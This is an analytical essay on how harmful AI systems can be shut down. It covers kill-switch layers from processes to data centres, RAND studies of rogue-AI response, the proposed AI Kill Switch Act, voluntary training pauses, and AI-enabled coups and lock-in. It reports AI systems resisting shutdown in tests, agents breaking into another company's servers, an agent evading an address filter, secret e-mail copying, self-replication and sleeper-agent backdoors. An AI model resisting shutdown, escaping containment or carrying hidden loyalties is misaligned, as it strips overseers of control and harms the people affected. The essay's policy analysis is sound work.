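Suppose a journalist tells the minister about the wrongly closed cases, and the minister decides to stop the agents responsible. She could tell them to stop, but that works only if they obey, and the models in the shutdown tests sometimes didn't. Ending the program that runs an agent doesn't require the agent's cooperation. Summer Yue finally used this method to stop the agent that was deleting her e-mail.

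Ending one program is rarely enough to shut down a harmful AI system, because an AI service depends on several layers of software, equipment and contracts. Different people control each layer, and each layer can fail in its own ways.

### From the process to the network

The running process is closest to the agent. This program feeds the model its input and carries out the commands the model returns. The agency's technicians can stop one process in seconds, but the agency runs thousands of them. Engineers also usually add another program that restarts any process that stops, so that a crash at night doesn't delay pension payments. Unless the technicians disable that program too, the agents will be running again within moments. The agents may also have started processes on machines that the technicians don't know about. And if the technicians stop the processes halfway through a payment run,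 some people may be paid twice and others not at all.

An agent needs credentials to act on a claimant's case. These are the passwords, keys and tokens that make other systems accept its commands. The staff who run the case database can withdraw the agents' permission to close cases while still letting them pay pensions. No other layer allows such a precise stop. This method fails if the staff overlook a credential, and agents can acquire credentials that nobody issued to them. If people and agents share a password, cancelling it also locks out the people.

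The model itself usually runs on its developer's service, and the agency sends it requests over the internet. The developer can close the agency's account, move the agency back to an earlier version or withdraw the model from every customer. *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal briefing from Mondaq, describes cutting users off from a data centre as the simplest kind of kill switch, and says it is effective because nearly all AI systems currently run in third-party data centres. But many businesses set up their software to switch to another company's model when the first one stops responding. If the agency has done this, a different model may take over with the same target and permissions, and close the same cases.

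Developers often rent machines from a cloud provider, which can suspend a customer's account and stop every machine in it. The provider can do this without the developer's help, which would matter if the developer had lost control of its systems. However, providers generally don't inspect what their customers run, so somebody has to tell them which account to suspend. If the system also has copies at a second provider, a suspension by one provider leaves the copies at the other running.

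To shut a system down at the data centre, people need to know only which building it is in. The operator can disconnect the machines, the electricity company can cut the power, and a government can send police to enforce the shutdown, though it cannot send them to a building in another country. If the power is cut, batteries and generators will keep the machines running unless somebody on site turns those off too. The cloud software may also move the system's work to another building automatically. Shutting down the whole building can affect its other users, which may include a hospital that keeps its records there.

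Finally, telecoms companies can block a system's network addresses or disconnect a whole region. The system keeps running, and it may have another route out, such as a satellite link or a private cable. Responders may also need the same network to coordinate.

With each step outwards, responders need to know less about the system but harm more bystanders. Gruetzemacher (2026) therefore matches the measure to the severity of the incident. His framework for AI systems that have left human control ranges from isolating machines and dividing up networks to denying the system computing power and shutting down services by regulation. This is sensible, but responders have to judge severity early, when they know least, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the hacking test continue in June.

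### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights as files that anyone can download and run. This can help defenders. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack, and no company could stop it from doing so. For the same reason, no company could have switched GLM-5.2 off if it had caused harm. A developer could build a remote shutdown into a model that runs on local machines, but according to Mondaq, this works only if the device is connected and the user doesn't disable the shutdown.

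The remaining layers still work, but responders have to apply them to one operator after another, and they don't know how many operators there are. Suppose a harmful system has 1,000 copies and each attempt to remove one succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of removing them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the failure rate per copy would have to be about one in 20,000. If a surviving copy can make more copies, the responders have to start again.

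The need for hardware limits how hard a harmful system can be to shut down. The largest models run only on many expensive chips, which are mostly in data centres that a determined government could find. Small models run on an ordinary computer, but they can do less.

A model whose developer keeps the weights private might escape in the same way if somebody stole the weights or the model copied itself. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the separate skills that self-replication would require. In December 2025 it reported that the best models succeeded in more than 60 per cent of these tests, but that a real attempt was unlikely to work. It had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously. OpenAI's agents have since taken over another company's servers, which suggests that the gap between the tests and real conditions has at least partly closed.

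### RAND's studies of emergencies

RAND, an American research organisation, has examined how governments would cope with an AI system that had already escaped control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and developers did not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection relied mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should set off an emergency response. Firewalls and other standard security tools might not be enough to contain a system, and containment could fail altogether if the system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

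They recommended a shared definition, compulsory reporting, containment measures that developers could use quickly, and clear rules for raising the alarm, with regular exercises to test them. OpenAI's 30-minute deadlines for responding to alerts are rules of this kind, but the company adopted them only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

RAND also ran an exercise on the decision itself, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In four separate runs, participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND designed the scenario so that the players learned who the attackers were only about a week into the game. A similar delay occurred in July 2026, when nine days passed between AI agents' first command on a Hugging Face production server and OpenAI's discovery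 that the agents were its own. A government that suspects a foreign state during such a delay may prepare the wrong response.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines the most extreme case, in which a system has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He considers three options that the United States could attempt alone and at short notice.

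The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where each sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take around 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more vulnerable, so people could lose electricity and communications while the AI system survived in shielded machines or came back from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate.

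Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could do it completely. Nobody controls the internet from a single point:

- The system that directs traffic between networks depends on many large operators, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
- Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root of the domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, have their headquarters in the United States. That makes this system an easier target. Stored copies would keep many names working for about a day, however, and an AI system could use the numbers directly.
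- More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables carry traffic between networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links would remain.

Any of these measures might slow the system's spread, but none would remove it, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet. Payments, traffic control, public safety, military operations and the control systems of power stations and factories all depend on the internet to some degree. A long internet shutdown could therefore cause much of the harm it was meant to prevent.

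Vermeer's last option is to use other software to attack the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete its copies. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the alternatives, but they do not exist yet. The hunter may be too weak to win if its makers restrict it enough to keep control, and they may be unable to stop it afterwards if they don't. It would have one advantage over the rogue system, because its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power.

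Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His pessimism is about a government acting alone against a system that has already spread worldwide. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but expects that countries with plans in place could take many of them at once. Such measures are much more likely to work while a system is still in a few known buildings.

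### How dependence raises the threshold for acting

An official who is able to stop a system must still decide whether she should. In the simplest model, she stops it if the expected harm is greater than the cost of stopping:

p × H > C

Here p is the probability she assigns to the system causing the harm, H is the size of that harm, and C is the harm that stopping the system would do. She should stop it once p exceeds C/H. Let H be 100. While the agency still has caseworkers who can take over, C might be 1, and she should stop the system if she is more than 1 per cent sure of the harm. If the agency has dismissed them and nobody else can pay nine million people, C might be 50, and she has to be more than 50 per cent sure. If C rises above 100, she should leave the system running even when she is certain of the harm.

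People depend on an AI system when withdrawing it would itself cause serious harm because no working substitute remains. This dependence is dangerous because it can make a harmful system hard to shut down even if the system doesn't resist, hide or become any more harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes human dependence among the reasons why a simple off switch may not be enough.

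The formula assumes that the stop will work. If it works only with probability s, the threshold rises to C/(s × H). With a cost of 50 and an even chance of success, the official would have to be certain of the harm for a stop just to break even. Someone trying to stop a widely copied model may be in that position.

She can lower the threshold if she is able to switch off just part of the system. Suspending only the agents' permission to close cases might do 2 units of harm, so a 2 per cent suspicion would be enough, and she could use the pause to find out more. A one-hour pause also does much less harm than a month without the service. But an official who can only switch off everything has to wait for strong evidence, and by then some of the harm may be irreversible.

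The formula also adds up harms to different people. If the minister stops the payments by mistake, millions of people will blame her within days, whereas if she waits, the harm falls on the claimants whose complaints her agency has already marked as resolved. She may therefore wait longer than she should under the formula.

C includes the disruption that continues until a service is running again, so it can be large even for a service that few people think about. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

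In June 2026 the US government caused a similar loss on purpose. Mondaq reports that the government feared hackers could use Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable to find and exploit security weaknesses, so it ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to separate American users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone. British customers lost access without warning.

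Businesses have recognised that a shutdown could affect them. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about what happens to companies if the authorities order a model shut down, and McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for it. Such plans would also help governments, because a shutdown does little harm to customers who have a working fallback. But if the fallback is another AI model with the same fault, the shutdown achieves little.

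### Who may order a shutdown

An emergency shutdown order is a legally binding order from a public authority to slow, restrict or stop an AI system. The June episode shows that a government can already do something close to this by sending a letter under export law, at least if the company obeys. But export law serves a different purpose. Britain has comparable powers under its Export Control Act 2002, and Mondaq notes that they exist mainly to keep high-risk technology from leaving the country, so they are a poor tool against a British system causing harm in Britain.

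The main American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Act covers such a system only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

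These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. They would report a "covered incident" to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days. Four kinds of event count:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
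- It conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by evading its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, after determining that such an incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the weights and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied, and the department must then verify this. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is treated as denied, and the company can go to a federal appeals court.

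Ordinary violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that only just passes the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, it would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue. A very large company might find it cheaper to pay than to comply, although the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

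The bill accounts for dependence on AI systems. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

It would do much less for the benefits agency's claimants. The agents are pursuing the target the ministry gave them, so it isn't clear that they have an unintended goal. The remaining criterion is the damage threshold. If 50,000 people each lost $1,000 a month, the losses would reach $100 million after two months, around the time some of them lost their homes.

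The bill might not have reached the break-in at Hugging Face either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents running commands on another company's servers are no longer in one. That reading seems fair, but it doesn't address the model being unreleased. The testing exclusion is useful because developers should not have to fear a shutdown order each time a test reveals something bad. Congress could keep that protection and still cover tests that harm outsiders.

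In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He expects misuse or unforeseen problems instead, and he fears a "false baseline of safety" in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to exceed it. He is probably right about speed, because the agents at Hugging Face needed only hours, while a company could take 15 days just to report an incident.

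But much of the bill's value is that companies would have to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, even if no official ever orders them to. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argue that no current law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. The failure of the automated kill switch in September suggests that it isn't safe to assume they can.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would involve and when it would be justified. The bill does specify who decides, but it leaves the decision to one cabinet member, sets no standard of proof, and does not require a judge to approve the order beforehand. A Secretary could abuse this power by switching off the product of a company that had offended the president. Requiring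 a judge's approval first would reduce that risk but lengthen D, the time people need to decide, when hours may matter. A court review within days of the order would be a reasonable compromise, but the bill does not guarantee one.

Justifying a shutdown also requires evidence, which the developer may not have kept. State laws require developers to report safety incidents, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) argues that they don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. H.R. 9917 requires a company to preserve records only once it receives an order, which is too late to protect the records the Secretary needed to justify that order. The Secretary would also depend heavily on what the company chose to disclose.

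On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, he would have to reintroduce it. McEachran lists two other proposals from September, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. The Stop Rogue AI Act would require the US standards institute to write guidelines for controlling AI agents.

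California may move sooner. In November a panel of four experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel would also require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, rather than just promise that they can. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which would bring officials in while they could still act. These are only recommendations, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly.

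Congress could still limit what California does. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, would stop states from imposing new requirements for incident reporting and outside audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but she has not published the text.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal takes the model off the European market but does not require the developer to stop running it elsewhere.

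China is approaching this through its general emergency management system. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that developers test models for dangerous abilities before release and agree in advance on what to do at each level of risk. Both measures would fit the preventive phases of China's existing framework.

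### When companies stop by themselves

Apart from the June order, the best-known stops of 2026 were voluntary. In August, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

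In September, OpenAI went further and announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter on internet addresses and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to the summer's incidents at US government websites. OpenAI had resumed at least some training by 17 October, when an agent wrote the scripts for secretly copying e-mail.

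On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions delayed the companies in a close race, and they count against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. But the companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume, and stopping was relatively easy. Nobody yet relied on GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving it cost OpenAI sales but did not interrupt any customer's work. If OpenAI had found the same fault six months after the release, it would have had to weigh the risk against the needs of everyone who had built on the model.

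## When AI systems enforce outcomes

When nobody will shut down a harmful AI system, the people it harms can still refuse to cooperate with it. If the system runs a benefits agency, for example, claimants can march on the agency, and any remaining staff can pay people against instructions. Refusals like these have brought down governments, because no human ruler can govern alone.

### Why rulers need other people

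Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, explains this dependence in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990). He lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey, their skills and knowledge, their habits of obedience, material resources, and the means to punish. All six depend on cooperation. Even punishment requires police officers willing to inflict it, and it works only if people fear it enough to give in. Sharp adds that rulers need more helpers when their control is more detailed.

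Scattered refusals rarely achieve much. Sharp thinks resistance has to be widespread and continue despite punishment, which usually takes independent organisations, such as religious groups, political parties and town governments. Without them, a ruler can deal with opponents one at a time.

Officials can also help by hesitating. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, East Germany, where the authorities had assembled police and soldiers to stop them. Without clear instructions from Berlin, local party leaders let the march go ahead, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later.

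In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly against governments and occupying powers. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people and were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. Chenoweth later found that campaigns almost never failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at their peak, although Bahrain's 2011 uprising was an exception.

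The comparison doesn't prove that nonviolence caused the difference, since people may choose it where the government is already weak. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In 2020 Chenoweth estimated that about a third of those since 2010 had succeeded, and attributed the decline partly to governments learning how to outlast them.

### What automation removes

If carrying out an unlawful order takes 100 officials, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.6 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and the order takes only five people, each with the same 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses rises to 77 per cent (0.95⁵).

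The assumption that people refuse independently is unrealistic, because people in the same office hear the same justifications and fear the same boss. Suppose instead that one order in ten is so shocking that each person has a 50 per cent chance of refusing it, and that nobody refuses the other nine. The average refusal rate is still 5 per cent, but the chance that nobody refuses a given order is about 90 per cent, whether it needs five people or 100. Refusals can also spread, because an official who sees a colleague refuse may find the courage to do the same. And a ruler who needs only five people can choose the five most loyal.

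A single refusal may also fail to stop the order. If the ruler can replace up to ten of the hundred, the original independent refusals stop him only about 1 per cent of the time. But a single person who leaks the order to a newspaper can alert everyone else. Large organisations are therefore better at preventing secret abuses than at preventing open ones that most of their staff accept.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) describes how AI agents could remove these checks. It uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their masters loyally and break the law whenever that benefits their masters. Such an agent doesn't fear prison, so prosecutors can't get evidence from it by offering a shorter sentence, and its owner may be able to erase its memory. Agents can leave more evidence than people do, as the 1,300 or so transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in show. But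 those transcripts helped because outside investigators were allowed to read them, and a ruler would have no reason to allow that.

Some human helpers will remain for a long time. Data centres need electricians, drones need mechanics, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. These workers could acquire some of the power that clerks and soldiers lose. But there are far fewer of them, and a mechanic who services a drone may never learn what it is used for.

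### How enforcement closes off objections

#### Surveillance, policing and weapons

To suppress opposition, a government has to find out who is objecting and where they are, then send someone to stop them. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly 180,000 informants, or about one person for every 60 inhabitants. AI systems can transcribe calls and read messages without informants, so a government no longer needs as many people for detailed control.

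People whose benefits have stopped might start a messaging group to compare their letters from the agency, which would reveal a pattern in the wrong decisions. If software reads the messages, the agency can identify the organisers while the group is still small and mark them as suspected fraudsters, leaving everyone else to object alone.

Weapons matter when people refuse to give in. The soldiers at Leipzig could have refused to shoot, but an autonomous weapon will hold fire only if its designers built it to. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that states are already deploying autonomous weapons in current conflicts. These conflicts are wars, not domestic policing, but a government could use some of the same equipment against a crowd of its own citizens.

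#### Payments, benefits and services

A benefits system cuts someone off by matching her to a record, applying a rule to it and stopping the payment. In an office with human staff, a caseworker could notice a mistake at any of these steps, or the staff could go on strike. When AI agents do this work, the claimant loses both protections. She also loses money she may need for her phone bill or a lawyer. Withholding her cooperation doesn't help, because the agency needs nothing from her.

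O'Keefe and colleagues give an example in which a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop the daily medicine a prisoner needs to save his eyesight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue her for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably cover the damages. If the warden is an AI system, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the system isn't a legal person, the medical staff believed the note, and the state itself is immune in this example.

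In January 2026 the US government began a similar use of AI in decisions about access to care. In a six-state pilot programme, private companies use AI tools to help decide in advance whether Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, will pay for certain treatments. The companies receive a share of the spending they avert. A licensed clinician must approve each refusal to pay and can still object, but the clinician works for a company that makes money from refusals.

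#### Rules that software makes impossible to break

Law usually threatens to punish people after they have done something, as a speed limit does. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose account O'Keefe and colleagues build on, contrasts this with architecture, which makes an act difficult or impossible, as a speed bump makes it difficult to speed.

Architecture gives people less chance to break a rule and defend themselves afterwards. Rosa Parks could defy the segregation rules on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 because nothing built into the bus enforced them. Her arrest set off a boycott that lasted more than a year. In the benefits agency, a caseworker could once accept a form without the right document and justify it to her supervisor later, but she can't do that if the software blocks her from saving an incomplete form.

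Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. In January 2026, the eSafety Commissioner announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The platforms are responsible for keeping teenagers out, so teenagers face no fine. Some have found ways around the software that checks their age. Two 15-year-olds asked the High Court to overturn the law, which they could do because judges, rather than the platforms, decide whether it is valid.

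Better software could cause a different problem, because people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. The workshop proceedings give the example of automatically monitoring the whole internet for violations of European data protection law. Such monitoring could give force to rules that authorities rarely enforce and legislators never meant to be applied so aggressively.

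### Robodebt and Horizon

Two government cases, Australia's Robodebt scheme and Britain's Horizon system, have already shown that an automated result can remain in force for a long time despite correct objections. Robodebt's central step was a division by 26 and Horizon was accounting software, so neither case involved advanced AI.

From 2015 to 2019, Robodebt looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. This gave false results for people with irregular work. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then correctly report no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on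 benefits. She would then have to prove her innocence, often with payslips that were years old.

Officials examined about 20,000 cases a year under the old process, while Robodebt sent about that many letters a week. According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would not comply with the law. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using averaging, and because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, other claimants could not rely on them. When a woman took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, and the government avoided a judgment. The government conceded a second case that November, after legal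 aid lawyers had continued it even though their client no longer owed anything either. In 2023 a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) established how much officials had known.

The Horizon software recorded the accounts of Post Office branches from 1999. Because of faults, it showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, had to make up the money. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 of them using evidence from Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. In 2025 a public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

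Subpostmasters complained from the beginning, but the Post Office told many of them that nobody else had a problem. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu, the system's supplier, held most of the evidence. Alan Bates, who lost his branch in 2003, eventually brought 555 claimants together, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. Parliament overturned most of the rest in May 2024, a few months after a television drama about Bates had caused public outrage.

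In both countries, the body enforcing the result also controlled the evidence against it and kept objectors apart. Independent courts, campaigners and journalists got the results corrected. They could still function because neither system had any power over them. AI systems that served the whole government might have that power.

The cases are also evidence against relying on human refusal. Investigators, lawyers and managers had to help with every Horizon prosecution, and for years there were not enough refusals to stop the prosecutions. People who believe the computer see no reason to refuse. A capable AI system might have detected that averaging misrepresents irregular incomes, or it might have answered each complaint so persuasively that fewer people appealed.

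### Coups with few human helpers

A coup requires far more from its helpers than a benefits office does, and soldiers who are asked to overthrow a government are more likely to realise that they have a choice. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined what would happen if AI systems took their place in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They identify three main dangers:

- Open loyalty. A head of state could insist that military AI systems follow his orders even where these break the law.
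- Secret loyalty. Someone who controls a system's training, such as the head of an AI company, could make it behave normally until he needs it. If that system helps to build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on.
- Exclusive access. A small group with much better AI than anyone else could use it to plan a coup, hack into other systems and design weapons, work that would otherwise take large teams of experts.

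People planning a coup might not need to automate the whole army. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar points out that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the military not to intervene, though she also notes that coups almost never occur in mature democracies. That record is less reassuring once AI systems do the soldiers' work, because it comes from a time when a coup needed people.

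Experiments suggest that secret loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. In a 2025 experiment, also at Anthropic, four teams tried to find a hidden objective that the company had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. A government that buys an AI system as a service usually has the same limited access as the fourth team. The hidden objective in that experiment was also much simpler than a plan to overthrow a government.

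Coup plotters might also lose power to their own AI systems, as Egypt's sultans lost it to the Mamluks. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a coup would make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier.

### Whether enforcement could make a regime permanent

Even the most repressive governments have ended, often because the ruler died or because colleagues or foreign enemies overthrew him. Stead and Hobbs list ways AI could prevent such endings. Loyal AI systems could replace the generals and ministers who might turn on a ruler, a lasting lead in AI could keep foreign rivals weak, and the ruler's values could persist in AI systems after his death. A state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to reverse is known as lock-in.

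Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed case for lock-in through enforcement in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They assume AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all intellectual work as well as people. Institutions usually drift because each generation interprets the founders' aims differently. An institution staffed by AI systems could store its aims exactly, together with the AI system that interprets them, and restart that system to consult it on new questions. It could also prevent rebellion from within by checking its other AI systems against the original and replacing any that had changed.

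Digital copies can last a very long time. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in a year, and the institution compares three copies every year and repairs any that differs from the other two. The record is at risk only if at least two copies are damaged in the same year, a chance of about three in a million. With five copies, at least three must be damaged, and the chance is about one in 100 million. Copies in distant places would also survive most natural disasters.

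Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions and plausibly trillions of years if no outside power could defeat it. They argue that this would be technically possible, not that it is likely. It would require developers to have solved alignment, at least well enough for the AI systems to pursue the stored aims reliably. It would also require one dominant power, or an agreement among the leading powers to enforce the arrangement together. The copying would also preserve any mistakes in the original aims.

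Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be humanity's most important century, but in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* he names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Nobody can test the claim that lock-in could last a billion years. It is easier to believe that a regime could outlast its founder by a century because no one inside could overthrow it. That would be alarming enough, since the regime would last for the whole lives of people born under it.

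Some forces work against this concentration of power. Hadshar suggests that competition could give many people access to equally capable AI, and that AI could make government more transparent. Most powerful people also have a reason to prevent a rival from taking everything. These forces will help most if they act early, because competitors cannot check a ruler who has already disarmed them.

### Law-following AI, and who defines the law

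Automated enforcers could still refuse orders. A developer could train an agent to refuse every unlawful order, and 100 copies that all refused would be a better safeguard than 100 officials who each might. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "law-following AI" for agents that would work loyally for their users, but only within the law, much as soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. For high-stakes uses, especially in government, they would require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it. They prefer law to the developer's own values because elected legislatures make law and courts can settle what it means.

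An agent of this kind might have refused to run Robodebt, given what the government's lawyers had concluded in 2014. It should also refuse to close the cases of people who plainly qualify for benefits. It might not have helped the subpostmasters, since the law required courts to presume that the computer was right.

The proposal first needs some law for the agents to follow. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), O'Keefe acknowledges that present law imposes duties on persons, so it makes little sense to tell an AI system to obey it. He would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Some participants at the 2025 workshop feared that this would draw attention away from developers. Others thought that an agent accused of breaking the law would also need some rights, such as a right to appeal.

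The technical difficulty is more serious. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns that an agent might obey the law only while somebody is checking. The shutdown tests could not rule out the same problem.

Even a perfectly obedient agent would have to interpret the law. Judges disagree about whether to follow a statute's literal words or its purpose, and the workshop proceedings list this among the choices designers would have to make. When thousands of officials interpret a rule differently, some of their disagreements reach a court. If every agent runs on the same model, one reading applies everywhere immediately, and the model's designers may have chosen that reading without realising that anyone would object.

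In early 2026, the US Department of War and Anthropic disagreed over whether the law was a sufficient limit on how the department could use Anthropic's models. The department wanted Anthropic to permit any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. An agent that followed only the law would have helped the department with any surveillance that was legal. Anthropic's exceptions offered more protection, but voters had not chosen them, and the company could drop them at any time.

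A ruler who controls the legislature can change the law to permit an order before giving it. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. Law-following AI agents might have enforced those laws more reliably than any civil service. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents also follow constitutional law, which could lead them to refuse. But if the courts were no longer independent, the agents would have to decide for themselves what the constitution meant, and people would have no way to overrule them if they were wrong.

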